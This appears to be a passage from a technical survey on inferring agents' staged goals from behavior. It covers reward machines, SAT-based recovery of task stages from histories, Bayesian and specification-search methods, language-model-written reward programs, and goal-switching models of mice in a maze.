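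The form of the memory doesn't reveal the reason for it. A reward machine can store beliefs too, as in the cookie example, and *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) searches for the one that makes a partly hidden environment as close to Markovian as possible. Behavior can be just as ambiguous. In one of Choi and Kim's problems, an agent on a five-by-five grid is only trying to reach the opposite corner, but it uses a controller with two memory states to alternate between stepping south and east, so it looks as if its task is to patrol in alternating steps.

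The two kinds of memory change by different rules. The formula for updating a belief contains probabilities of states and observations but no rewards. An observer who knows the agent's model of the world and what it has seen can therefore calculate its beliefs without knowing its goal. Progress in a reward machine changes by the rule

u′ = δ(u, L(s′))

where u is the current node, L(s′) is the event that the labeling function finds in the new state, and δ is the machine's rule for moving between nodes. This rule is part of the goal. A stop at the pharmacy moves the courier to the next stage if the task is to deliver a parcel from there, and changes nothing if the task is to deliver a letter from somewhere else. The observer has to assume a goal before calculating the agent's progress.

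As a result, an observer with a perfect model of an agent's beliefs can still misread a staged goal. Suppose the agent that checks two rooms in turn never makes a mistake and always knows where it is, and that the rooms are equally far from its dock. Its controller has two memory states, "left due" and "right due". Suppose also that the observer knows the whole controller and uses Choi and Kim's conditions to find a reward over positions and actions.

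At the dock, the agent's belief is the same in both memory states: it is certain that it is at the dock. For the controller to be optimal, the agent in "left due" must not be able to gain by acting as it would in "right due", and the reverse must also hold. The reward doesn't depend on the memory state, so both conditions can be true only if the two memory states have equal value. If x and y are the discounted rewards from one trip to the left room and one to the right, and g is the discount over a trip, then

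V(left due) = x + g · V(right due)

V(right due) = y + g · V(left due)

and the two values are equal only if x = y. For example, a reward of 1 for entering either room passes the test. But an agent with this reward could check the left room forever and lose nothing by ignoring the right one. The observer knows the agent's beliefs and has its memory in full view, yet cannot express the requirement that it take turns, because none of the candidate rewards can depend on which room is due.

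Conversely, an agent doing a task in stages can look like one that lacks information. Suppose a courier has a parcel for one of two clinics. Delivering to the right clinic gives a reward of 1, delivering to the wrong one gives −1, and either ends the round. A clerk at a kiosk knows the address, but stopping there adds two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking first is worth 0.81 times as much as a certain, direct delivery. If the courier assigns probability p to the likelier clinic, riding straight there is worth 2p − 1 on the same scale. Asking is therefore better if p is below 0.905.

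If an observer considers only the courier's beliefs and assumes a single-stage delivery, the stop at the kiosk implies that the courier was at most 90.5 percent sure of the address. But a courier who knows the address and needs the clerk's signature before delivering would make the same stop and ride on to the same clinic. If this happens every day for a year, the observer has to conclude that the courier never learns the address. Similarly, if the agent in the room with the light was instructed to touch the lamp before going to the target, a method that allows only for poor vision or a liking for light would wrongly attribute its behavior to one of those two causes.

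### Supplying the stages in advance

The methods above can handle the patrol when it is modeled with product states. But they assume that the observer knows how the state changes. Since a product state includes the agent's progress, the observer has to know which events complete a stage.

With those rules, the observer could track hidden nodes as Straub and colleagues track hidden beliefs, but with a different representation of uncertainty. Their method uses bell curves, which they expect to be inaccurate when a belief has several separate peaks. A belief about whether the left or the right room is due can have separate peaks, because nothing lies between the two possibilities. For a task with a few nodes, the observer can instead keep one probability per node.

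In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) start with demonstrations and a task description that a person writes in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as monitoring several places in a certain order. They translate the description into an automaton, which has stages like a reward machine but no rewards, and combine it with the POMDP. They look for a reward and a policy that match the expert's average behavior, otherwise keep the choice of actions as random as possible, and satisfy the description with at least a chosen probability.

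The learned policy can also have a finite-state controller. The model then handles the two reasons for memory separately, with the automaton recording the stage of the task and the controller compensating for what the agent cannot see. However, the controller is part of the policy the learner will use, not an estimate of the expert's memory.

Djeumou and colleagues tested the method in a maze of 14 cells. The learner must reach the exit quickly and avoid two bad cells. It sees only the walls next to it, so six of the corridor cells look identical, and it slips 10 percent of the time. Learning is hardest when the expert can see the whole maze, because the learner must then imitate choices based on information it doesn't have. Without a task description, a memoryless policy performed 57 percent worse when it learned from this expert than when it learned from one with a limited view. The gap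 was 18 percent with ten memory states, and it almost disappeared when the learner had the task description.

These results show that both memory and knowledge of the task help, but the maze experiment provides little evidence about task progress. Djeumou and colleagues used the description "never enter a bad cell", with a required probability of at least 90 percent, and such a rule has no steps to complete. The aerial-vehicle experiment by Memarian and colleagues is more relevant because the order of visits mattered, but their method requires a fully visible world.

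A task description also limits what the observer can find out. If the writer leaves out the clerk's signature, the method will look for a reward that explains the stop at the kiosk in some other way. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* drops the description and tries to use the agent's behavior to recover both the stages and the events that separate them.

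## What can an observer recover from complete histories?

An observer who has no description of the task can still compare what the agent does in the same place after different histories. Shehab and colleagues worked out how much of a reward machine this comparison reveals. Earlier methods for learning reward machines mostly relied on seeing the nodes or the rewards, or on an expert who answered questions, as in the aerial-vehicle experiment of Memarian and colleagues. Shehab and colleagues' observer sees neither nodes nor rewards, but knows how the world works, which event label belongs to each state, and an upper limit on the number of nodes. The observer also knows how likely the agent is to take each action after every possible history since the start of the task.

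### The history policy

That last piece of knowledge is the history policy, the agent's action probabilities given the current state and everything that led up to it. Shehab and colleagues call it a prefix tree policy, and they record "everything that led up to it" as a sequence of event labels, σ. The agent itself acts on its product state. The two policies are related by

π_H(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ))

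The left side is the observed probability of action a in state s after the labels σ. The right side is the agent's policy over product states. The machine starts at node u₀, and δ*(u₀, σ) is the node it reaches by applying its transition rule to each label in turn. The observer knows the left side for every state and history, and has to infer the rest.

Suppose the agent that guards two rooms from a dock begins its round with the left room. The labels are "dock", "left" and "right". With probability 0.95, the agent turns left after the history "dock" and right after "dock, left, dock".

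Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the best policies for them produce the same history policy. The best policy is the one that maximizes total discounted reward plus a bonus for varied choices, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. An observer cannot distinguish policy-equivalent machines by watching behavior in that environment, however long they watch. Such machines may differ only in the names of their nodes, or they may differ in their rewards. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes no choices, so a machine that gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise is equivalent to one that gives 6 and 5. For machines with a single node, this is the familiar ambiguity of standard IRL.

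### From different behavior to different nodes

The method relies on a lemma. If an agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories led to different nodes. If they had led to the same node, the product state would have been the same, and so would the action probabilities, because the agent has only one set of them for each product state.

Identical behavior at the junction, however, doesn't show that the stage is the same. A courier who has to visit a pharmacy and then the bank beside it rides west from the junction at both stages.

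Every pair of histories that leads to different behavior in the same state gives the observer a constraint on the machine. Shehab and colleagues pass these constraints to a SAT solver, a program that takes yes-or-no variables and a list of rules, and either finds values that satisfy all the rules or proves that none exist. Each variable represents whether label k takes the machine from node i to node j. One rule requires every node to have exactly one next node for each label. Another requires the two histories in each pair to end at different nodes. Under an optional third rule, repeating a label has no further effect, which suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room. The solver tries machines with one node, then two, and so on, so the first machine it finds is the smallest that fits.

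The two-room patrol is small enough to solve by hand. In a two-node machine, each of three labels leads from each node to one of the two nodes, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidates. The agent behaves differently after "dock" and after "dock, left, dock", which rules out every one-node machine and 48 of the 64 two-node machines. Histories of up to five labels rule out all but two machines. In one of them, "left" leads to the node "right due", "right" leads to the node "left due", and "dock" changes nothing.

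The other surviving machine switches nodes every time the agent returns to the dock. Each node means that one room is due while the agent is at the dock, and that the other is due while the agent is in a room. This machine predicts exactly the same behavior because the agent never spends two steps in a row at the dock. If the agent could wait there for a step, the machine would imply that waiting changes which room is due, and the next few turns would show that it doesn't. The two machines are policy-equivalent in this building, but not in one where the agent can wait at the dock. The rule about repeated labels eliminates the second machine without any new observations, but the observer needs a reason to believe the rule.

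Some of the evidence comes from the agent's mistakes. The history "dock, left, dock, left, dock" occurs only because the agent goes to the wrong room on 5 percent of trips. It shows that a second visit to the left room doesn't make the left room due again. If the agent never made a mistake, eight of the 64 machines would fit everything it did. The bonus for varied choices avoids this problem in the theory because it gives every action some probability, so every possible history eventually occurs.

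Once the solver has found the nodes and the rules for moving between them, the observer can treat product states as ordinary states. The observer can then use standard IRL to find the rewards, requiring each reward to depend only on the current node and the next label.

### How long the histories have to be

Histories can be of any length, so the list of constraints has no end. Shehab and colleagues proved that the observer can stop at a finite depth, where depth means the number of labels in the longest histories used. If the world has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, a depth of

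|S| · u_max²

is enough for the method to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

For the proof, suppose that a candidate machine satisfies every constraint up to this depth but sends a longer pair of histories to the same node, although the agent acts differently after them. We run the true machine and the candidate side by side along the first history and record the state of the world, the true node and the candidate's node at each step. There are at most |S| · u_max² combinations of the three, so a history longer than that must repeat one. We then cut out everything between the two occurrences. What remains is still a possible history, and it ends in the same combination. After enough cuts, no combination repeats and the history is within the limit.

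The same procedure shortens the second history. Each shortened history ends at the same true node as its original, so the agent still acts differently after one than after the other. But the candidate still sends both to a single node. This breaks a constraint the candidate was assumed to satisfy, so no such candidate can exist.

For the patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, with at most four nodes, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice a depth of 6 was enough. The solver found that only six of the about 4.3 billion ways to connect four nodes with four labels fit. All six were the true machine with its nodes renamed, because the starting node is fixed and the other three can swap names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The rule about repeated labels reduced the number of pairs of histories from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver's time from seven seconds to less than one.

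The gap between depths 6 and 256 matters because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with depth. Four labels can form at most 4,096 sequences of length 6, but about 10¹⁵⁴ of length 256. An observer can also check that a small depth was enough by having the solver list every machine of the permitted size that satisfies the constraints. The true machine always satisfies them, so it must be on the list. If all the listed machines are policy-equivalent, the observer can use any of them.

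The necessary history depth depends on the building's layout as well as the task. In a second version of the patrol, Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms. The agent had to cross the hallway after each room, so the shortest route to the last node passed through five labels instead of three. They used histories of depth 9 to recover the machine.

The guarantee also holds only if the limit on nodes is correct. Suppose the two-room guard also checks a cellar every tenth round. With four places and a limit of two nodes, the observer would stop at 4 × 2² = 16 labels, or about four rounds, and would have seen no sign that the guard is counting.

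### When the agent has stopped

In one test, the method returned a machine smaller than the true one. A simulated robot had three colored blocks and three piles, which allow 60 arrangements. It had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step afterward. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received a reward of 0.2 once and nothing afterward. The true machine has four nodes: the start, the halfway point, success and permanent failure.

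The robot earns 1 per step after success and nothing after failure, whatever it does, so it moves blocks at random in both cases. At a depth of 8, the solver found a machine that merges success and failure into one node when the limit was three nodes, and more than 1,000 machines fitted when the limit was four.

Shehab and colleagues conclude that singling out a machine of the true size would take longer histories. Longer histories might rule out some of the 1,000, but their lemma implies that no history, however long, could distinguish success from failure. After either ending, the robot behaves randomly in every arrangement forever, so no pair of histories can supply the necessary constraint. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine.

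The smaller machine can still describe what the robot was trying to do. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A machine that gives a reward of 100 on completion and nothing afterward therefore gives the robot the same incentives before the end. An observer can learn from the robot's earlier moves that it was heading for the second arrangement and away from the forbidden one, but can't tell from its moves after the end which of the two it reached.

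Idleness is weak evidence that an agent has what it wanted, because an agent may also stop when its goal becomes impossible. A courier sitting on a bench may have delivered everything, or may have found that the clinic has closed for good. If the courier would sit there in the same way in either case, the observer has to rely on the events and choices that came before. A temporary failure is easier to distinguish from success, because a courier who still has the parcel will get up when the clinic reopens.

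### From probabilities to demonstrations

So far the observer has known the exact probability of each action after each history, but a real observer has a limited number of recordings. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the published version of the paper, extends the method to this case. The extended method estimates each probability by counting how often the agent took the action in the same state after the same history.

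Counting creates a new difficulty. Two sets of counts almost always differ a little by chance, and according to the lemma any real difference, however small, means a different node. The observer therefore needs to know which differences are too large to be luck. If the agent has been in a given state n times after a given history, and |A| is the number of available actions, then

P(error > ε) ≤ (2^|A| − 2) · exp(−n ε² / 2)

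The error is the sum, over all actions, of the gaps between estimated and true probabilities. The method sets ε to half the observed gap between the two histories and adds their bounds. It accepts the pair as a constraint only if the total bound is below a chosen threshold.

For the two-room patrol, the agent turns left 95 percent of the time after one history and 5 percent after the other, a gap of 1.8. With a threshold of 0.05, 11 visits to the dock after each history are enough. If the agent turned left 55 percent of the time in one stage and 45 percent in the other, 877 visits after each history would be needed. Longer histories require more recordings, because each additional choice splits the recordings into smaller groups.

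Some of the accepted pairs will still be wrong, and a single wrong constraint can make the problem unsolvable. Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to a version of the problem called weighted MAX-SAT. The machine must still have exactly one next node for each node and label, but the solver satisfies as many of the pairs as it can instead of all of them.

They tested how many 20-step demonstrations the method needs on two block-stacking tasks. In the first, the robot builds three arrangements in order. The second is the task with the forbidden arrangement, limited to three nodes. In both, the best possible result is two machines that differ only in the names of two nodes.

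| Demonstrations | Machines that fit, three arrangements in order | Machines that fit, forbidden arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the second task, more than two machines always remain. One of them wrongly treats the forbidden arrangement as harmless once the robot is halfway through the task. To rule it out, the observer would have to see the robot return to the first arrangement after passing through the forbidden one, and compare what it does there with what it did there before. But by then the robot is moving blocks at random, and it returns too rarely for even a million demonstrations to rule the machine out.

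A simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in order was a harder test, because its positions and speeds are continuous. Shehab and colleagues divided them into about 17.4 million states and recorded a million trajectories. Between 1.4 and 1.9 percent of the accepted pairs were wrong. When the solver treated every pair as a strict rule, it found no machine, while the MAX-SAT version found two. The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, so the ambiguity came from gaps in the data, not from the errors.

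### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes an optimal agent, but the method uses this assumption only in its last step, which calculates the rewards. The observer can find the nodes and the rules for moving between them as long as the agent's action probabilities depend only on its product state, even if the agent is a courier who always takes the scenic route. The calculated rewards are less reliable because they depend on the agent making the best choices in the precise sense defined above. Real behavior generally doesn't fit such a model perfectly, as Shehab and colleagues note about their recordings of mice in a maze.

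The weaker condition can fail too, since progress is not the only thing that changes how an agent acts. Suppose a courier takes a different turn at the junction after reading a notice about the pharmacy's opening hours. By the lemma, the solver must put the histories before and after the notice at different nodes, although the task has not moved forward. Practice and tiredness can have the same effect. The method recovers any memory that follows from the recorded events and affects behavior, so the observer still has to decide whether that memory is about progress. The condition also fails if the courier sometimes forgets having collected a parcel, because the same events then lead to different nodes on different days.

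The observer can run the solver without knowing the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and needs them only to calculate rewards. However, the result applies only to the environment where the observer watched the agent. Two machines that are policy-equivalent there may lead to different behavior elsewhere, as the example of waiting at the dock shows. Shehab and colleagues work with a fixed environment, and an observer who can change it or question the agent can learn more.

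Event labels are a more serious requirement. Suppose the observer of the two-room patrol gives both rooms the same label, "room". The recorded history then shows only how many visits the agent has made. The chance that the agent turns left is 95 percent on the first trip, 9.5 percent on the second, 86 percent on the third and 17 percent on the fourth. The figures drift toward 50 percent but never repeat, because the agent's occasional mistakes add up and the observer can no longer detect them from the label. By the lemma, every trip then needs a new node, so no finite machine fits, although the agent needs only two nodes. An observer who sees the number of nodes grow with the depth of the histories should suspect the labels. Some methods try to find the events as well as the machine. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents one that learns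 both from video of robots handling objects.

Finally, the observer has to watch from the first step. Suppose the recordings of the two-room patrol begin at random moments when the agent is at the dock. At the start of a recording, the agent turns left half the time. After visiting the right room, it turns left 95 percent of the time, and after visiting the left room, 5 percent. The agent therefore shows three different behaviors in the same place, so the solver returns a machine with three nodes. Two are the real stages of the patrol. The third, where the agent appears indifferent to which way it turns, exists only because the observer doesn't yet know which room is due.

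An observer who starts watching late but already knows the true machine can often work out which node the agent is in. In the patrol task, one visit to either room is enough, because each room's label leads to the same node whatever node the agent was in before. But if a courier collects a parcel on one visit to a depot and drops one off on the next, and both visits have the label "depot", then each visit switches the node. A late observer can't learn which kind of visit comes next, however many they count.

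## How are staged tasks inferred from a few imperfect demonstrations?

Recovering a staged task exactly can take a million demonstrations, as it did for Shehab and colleagues in one block-stacking task. An observer with only a few recordings, some containing mistakes, has to look for the most probable task instead.

### Searching the space of reward machines

Topper and colleagues took this approach in 2024, before the work on exact recovery. Because the observer sees the event labels, each candidate machine R fixes the node at every recorded action, and its probability given the demonstrations D is

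P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π_i π_R(a_i | s_i, δ*(u₀, σ_i))

Here σ_i is the sequence of labels before the i-th action, and π_R is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent that follows R. The candidates are all machines with a fixed number of nodes and a fixed list of possible rewards. Each machine assigns a next node and a reward to every combination of node and label. For the two-room patrol, with three labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 4,096 machines with two nodes and about 10 million with three nodes.

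Ramachandran and Amir average many reward functions drawn from the posterior, but it is unclear what an average of machines with different structures would mean. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine by simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes changes. It accepts every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse machine, which helps it escape dead ends. As a "temperature" T falls during the search, it accepts worse machines less often. Changing one entry at a time left the search stuck, so each proposal changes about half of the entries at first and only one or two later.

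The prior P(R) favors machines that mostly stay at the same node and mostly give no reward. With three nodes and two possible rewards, each move to a different node makes a machine three times less probable in advance, and so does each nonzero reward. Thousands of recorded actions would swamp this preference. Ordinary annealing tempers the evidence and the prior alike, but Topper and colleagues temper only the evidence, and accept a new machine R₂ in place of R₁ with probability

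min(1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂) / P(R₁))

The researchers also use a fixed T to choose the final machine, and by setting T they decide how to balance evidence against simplicity. In their first task, T was 200, so 25,000 recorded actions counted for about as much as 125 would have.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and water | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
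| Deliver coffee, avoiding decorations | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver strong coffee (worth 2) or weak (worth 1) | 300 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The learner can beat the expert because the expert sometimes makes mistakes, while the learner fully optimizes the reward it has inferred. The inferred machine was exactly right for the one-coffee task and had one harmless error for the two-coffee task. In the recharging task, it left out the rule that a wet robot must dry itself with a towel before recharging. Recharging while wet came up too rarely in the demonstrations to affect the inference much. The learner still earned a perfect score because its best route doesn't cross water.

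In their abstract, Topper and colleagues write that their method compares favorably with an existing one, but they didn't run the existing method because they judged it too slow. It would have had to compare trillions of pairs of candidates. Their method needs to know the number of nodes in advance, and they used 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, which is more than a few.

### Rules about a whole run

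The method they did not run comes from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which also introduced the recharging task. The method treats a goal as a yes-or-no rule about a whole run, such as "never recharge while wet". Checking this rule takes two bits of memory: whether the robot is wet now, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. The observer doesn't need to specify these bits, because they follow from the rule.

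The score of a rule depends on only two rates. If p is the share of the N demonstrations that obey the rule, and q is the share of runs with random actions that would obey it, the rule's probability is roughly proportional to

exp(N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

provided that p is at least q. Suppose all five demonstrations obey a rule. If 1 percent of random runs obey it too, it scores 100⁵, or 10 billion. If half of them do, it scores only 2⁵, or 32. A demonstration that breaks the rule lowers the score without ruling the rule out, so the method tolerates mistakes.

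In the experiment, the robot already had the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the algorithm found exactly the missing rule in about 95 seconds. But the scoring formula has no penalty for complicated rules. Among rules that the same demonstrations obey, it ranks highest the one that random runs obey least often. At the extreme, that rule would be to do exactly what one of the five demonstrations did. The algorithm could not choose such a rule here because the simple grammar that generated the 930 candidates cannot express it.

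Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, moved the approach to the maximum causal entropy model and cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, then dropped the short list of candidates. They search all finite automata over a given set of labels, without knowing in advance how much memory the task needs, and look for the lowest value of

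U = size of the task's description + θ · surprise of the demonstrations

The surprise is −ln of the demonstrations' probability under the task, and θ, which sets its weight, was 1 in their experiments.

In one example, a robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for the charger. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be surprising. The algorithm therefore marks the direct route as a hypothetical failure, finds small automata that agree with this label, picks one, and looks for the next surprise. When the algorithm was given the rules about lava and the charger, it found the drying rule from this one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and neither rule given, it found the drying rule and also inferred that lava ends the task. Other parts of the automata were still wrong because the grid offered no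 way to tell the alternatives apart; as the paper notes, an observer cannot learn that an agent avoids a kind of tile that never appears.

One run with a slip was enough to find a rule that Topper and colleagues' search missed after 1,000 runs. The two algorithms differ in many ways, but the content of the demonstrations probably matters most, because even a large number of runs provides no evidence about a stage that the agent never enters.

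### Sequences of hidden subgoals

An observer can explain each part of a run by the place the agent was heading for, rather than look for one rule behind the whole run. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) extends a 2012 method by Michini and How that gives every recorded decision a hidden subgoal. The number of subgoals is not fixed in advance. A decision joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of decisions already assigned to it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a small fixed weight. The 2012 method ignores the order of the decisions, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from a change of subgoal.

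Šošić and colleagues offer two replacements. In one, each state has a single subgoal, and nearby states tend to share it. In the other, decisions made close together in time tend to share a subgoal. The state-based version fails on the two-room patrol, as any memoryless model does, because it has to give the dock one subgoal. The time-based version can assign different subgoals to a left turn at 10:00 and a right turn at 10:05.

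However, the time-based version's only memory is the timestamp. It can show when the guard was heading for each room, but it has no rule that the right room is due once the left has been checked. If the guard stops to talk for ten minutes, the model gives no basis for expecting the same turn afterward. Šošić and colleagues point out that if a rational, fully informed agent in an unchanging world seems to vary its policy over time, either its rewards change or its decisions depend on something missing from the recorded state.

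They also found that the usual Boltzmann formula puts subgoals in odd places, such as the corners of a grid or where the recording stops. This matters for staged tasks because a recording may end before the agent reaches its next target. They corrected most of the problem by rescaling action values so that the worst available action gets 0 and the best gets 1.

### Programs written by language models

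A program can store variables, so it can track stages and, unlike a finite reward machine, count without limit. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) use this advantage by writing rewards in a language with built-in memory. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to propose programs that explain demonstrations, but these programs make little use of stored variables.

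*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model examples of expert and random behavior and asks it to write a reward function in Python. The model then revises the code repeatedly, guided by examples that the current version scores badly. With only eight expert runs per task, agents trained on the resulting rewards succeeded in every attempt at a simulated task that involves opening two doors. A standard imitation method with 2,000 expert runs succeeded in 37 percent of attempts.

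The template for the code, however, is a function of the current state, and the search evaluates it on separate states. In the door tasks, the only positive examples were the final states of the expert runs. It is hard to tell from a picture of two open doors which one opened first, and Sapora and colleagues report that the model often proposed rewards that ignored the order. They could correct this by adding a run with the wrong order as a negative example. One of their printed programs, for setting a timer on a phone, contains a step counter and a "goal achieved" flag. But the counter never affects the reward and the code never switches the flag on, so the reward depends only on the current screen.

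*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents a task's stages in the output of a program. A model that takes images and text proposes Python programs, each of which turns the initial scene into a specification for a robot planner. The specification can list subgoals in order and add constraints, such as keeping a mug upright. The robot's position in the list of subgoals is its memory of task progress. Because the program runs only once, at the start, it can branch on which objects are present but not on a later accident, such as a slip into water. The list is finite, so it can describe a delivery round but not an endless patrol.

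The planner then scores how reasonable the demonstration would have been under each program. It generates other plans that would have met the same specification, and a detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. On 25 simulated tasks about moving and ordering objects, the inferred programs led to success in 30 percent of new scenes after one demonstration and 59 percent after three, compared with 19 and 22 percent without the planner's scores. On ten harder tasks with conditions and counting, success after three demonstrations was 24 percent, compared with 14 percent without the scores.

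*RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from written task descriptions, which avoids the inference problem but requires someone to describe the task.

### How much evidence memory needs

A model with more memory can always fit a record at least as well as one with less, so the observer has to decide how much the fit must improve to justify the extra memory.

Suppose an agent keeps returning to a junction and makes the turn that is due 90 percent of the time. A stage-aware model predicts that turn with probability 0.9, and a memoryless model gives each turn 0.5. A correct turn favors memory by log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A wrong turn counts against memory by log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.32 bits. The average gain per visit is

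0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits

This is the bracketed quantity in the 2017 formula for scoring rules, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, measured in bits.

The memoryless model starts with an advantage because it is simpler. For the patrol, a two-node machine with rewards of 0 or 1 needs six next nodes and six rewards, which take 12 bits to write down. A one-node machine needs only three rewards, which take 3 bits. With a little added for stating the number of nodes, the difference is about 10 bits, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 against memory. At 0.53 bits of evidence per visit, the observer needs about 19 visits to overcome those odds.

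| Chance that the agent makes the turn that is due | Average gain per visit | Visits needed to overcome 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 345 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 85 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 11 |

These figures are averages. With a 90 percent agent, the evidence from 19 visits exceeds 10 bits only 42 percent of the time, and raising that chance above 95 percent takes about 38 visits. Rare stages take longer to detect. If the guard checks the cellar only every tenth round, 19 relevant choices require about 190 rounds, and until then a model with no cellar stage scores better because of the penalty.

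A single demonstration can still be enough if it contains a long enough detour. Suppose a wet robot takes four steps away from the charger and toward the drying tile, and each step has probability 0.9 under the staged task and 0.1 under a plain recharging task. Together, the four steps give 4 × log₂ 9 = 12.7 bits of evidence for the staged task, which exceeds the penalty. But they don't show that the detour depends on being wet, since the robot might visit the drying tile on every run. A second demonstration in which a dry robot goes straight to the charger would be evidence against that possibility.

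### When memory explains noise

With enough nodes, a machine can fit any finite recording, including the agent's mistakes. Suppose every position has its own label, and a machine has one node for each step of a 100-step recording. At each node, it rewards the agent for entering the position that came next in the recording, and it gives no further reward once the agent deviates. The best policy for this machine reproduces the recording exactly and does not help predict what the agent would do on another occasion.

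A penalty on the machine's size guards against memorizing random turns. If an agent's turns are coin tosses, a machine that memorizes them gains at most 1 bit per turn, but specifying each turn also takes 1 bit, so memorizing brings no net gain. With a real pattern, the observer has to specify the machine only once and gains from it on every later visit.

The penalty also has to grow with the number of machines the observer tries. If the turns are coin tosses, the chance that a given machine beats the memoryless model by k bits through luck is at most 1 in 2^k. A 10-bit penalty is therefore enough when the observer tries one machine, but in a search of all 10 million three-node machines for the patrol, one could easily gain 10 bits by luck. A penalty of about 23 bits would allow for the size of the search, and would raise the required number of visits from 19 to 44.

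Starting with a small machine doesn't solve the problem if the observer requires a perfect fit. Hyde and Santos begin with two nodes and add another only when no machine of the current size can explain the observed rewards. This is reasonable when the same move at the same stage always earns the same reward. But the same rule could add a node for a slip if it were applied to the actions of a person who sometimes makes mistakes. A probabilistic score can instead treat the slip as an unlikely action, with a penalty of 2.32 bits in the junction example.

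Even a large gain in bits shows only that something hidden and lasting affects the agent's choices. A model in which the agent switches between two goals might predict the same turns just as well.

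## Has the agent changed its goal or reached the next stage of one goal?

Early studies that fitted IRL models to animals assumed that a single reward function governed all of an animal's behavior. More recently, neuroscientists have built models that let the animal's goals change over time. Most of the models discussed below give an animal several reward functions and a hidden mode, an unobserved label for the one it is currently following. If a thirsty mouse runs to water and then runs home, these models imply that it stopped wanting water and started wanting home. But the mouse could make the same trip with one goal throughout, if reaching water was the first stage of that goal and returning home was the next.

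### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of this work uses one set of recordings. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, in which mice moved freely in the dark between a home cage and a maze for seven hours. The maze has 127 nodes, and its passages fork six times between the entrance and the dead ends. At each node a mouse can stay, turn left, turn right or reverse. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at a port in one of the dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty and had no port. The mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour, and the thirsty ones could run the correct route to the port after about ten drinks.

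Because of the 90-second rule, the reward depends on when the mouse last drank. A mouse at the port gets water if it last drank 20 minutes ago, but not if it last drank 20 seconds ago. Its position is the same in both cases, so a model that predicts its next move needs something to stand in for the mouse's memory. Four models of these recordings each use a different substitute.

### Four substitutes for memory

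Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change smoothly. Their model, DIRL, adds up a few maps of the maze:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k,t · u_k(s)

Here u_k(s) is the reward that map k assigns to position s, and α_k,t is the weight of that map t seconds after the mouse enters the maze. The weights can change only gradually. For the thirsty mice, DIRL found a "water" map and a "home" map. The water map had the larger weight at first, and the home map overtook it after about six seconds. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue.

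DIRL's weights follow the same time course in every run, so the model keeps track only of elapsed time. If a mouse stopped to groom on its way to the port, the weight on water would fall before the mouse arrived. DIRL therefore needs runs with similar timing, and Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200.

A mouse is unlikely to tire in six seconds. The port is six forks into the maze, so a mouse passing about one node per second would reach it at around that time. The selected runs also averaged only about 20 decisions, recorded one second apart, so a mouse that drank once could not have drunk again before a typical run ended. The shift from water to home may simply mark when most of the mice had finished drinking.

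*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaced the drifting weights with separate modes, each with its own reward function. In its model, HIQL, the mouse is in one mode at a time and may switch at each step. The chance of a switch depends only on the current mode, so that mode is the model's only memory. For the thirsty mice, Zhu and colleagues settled on two modes, "thirsty" and "tired". Both modes tended to last, and mice moved from thirsty to tired more often than the reverse.

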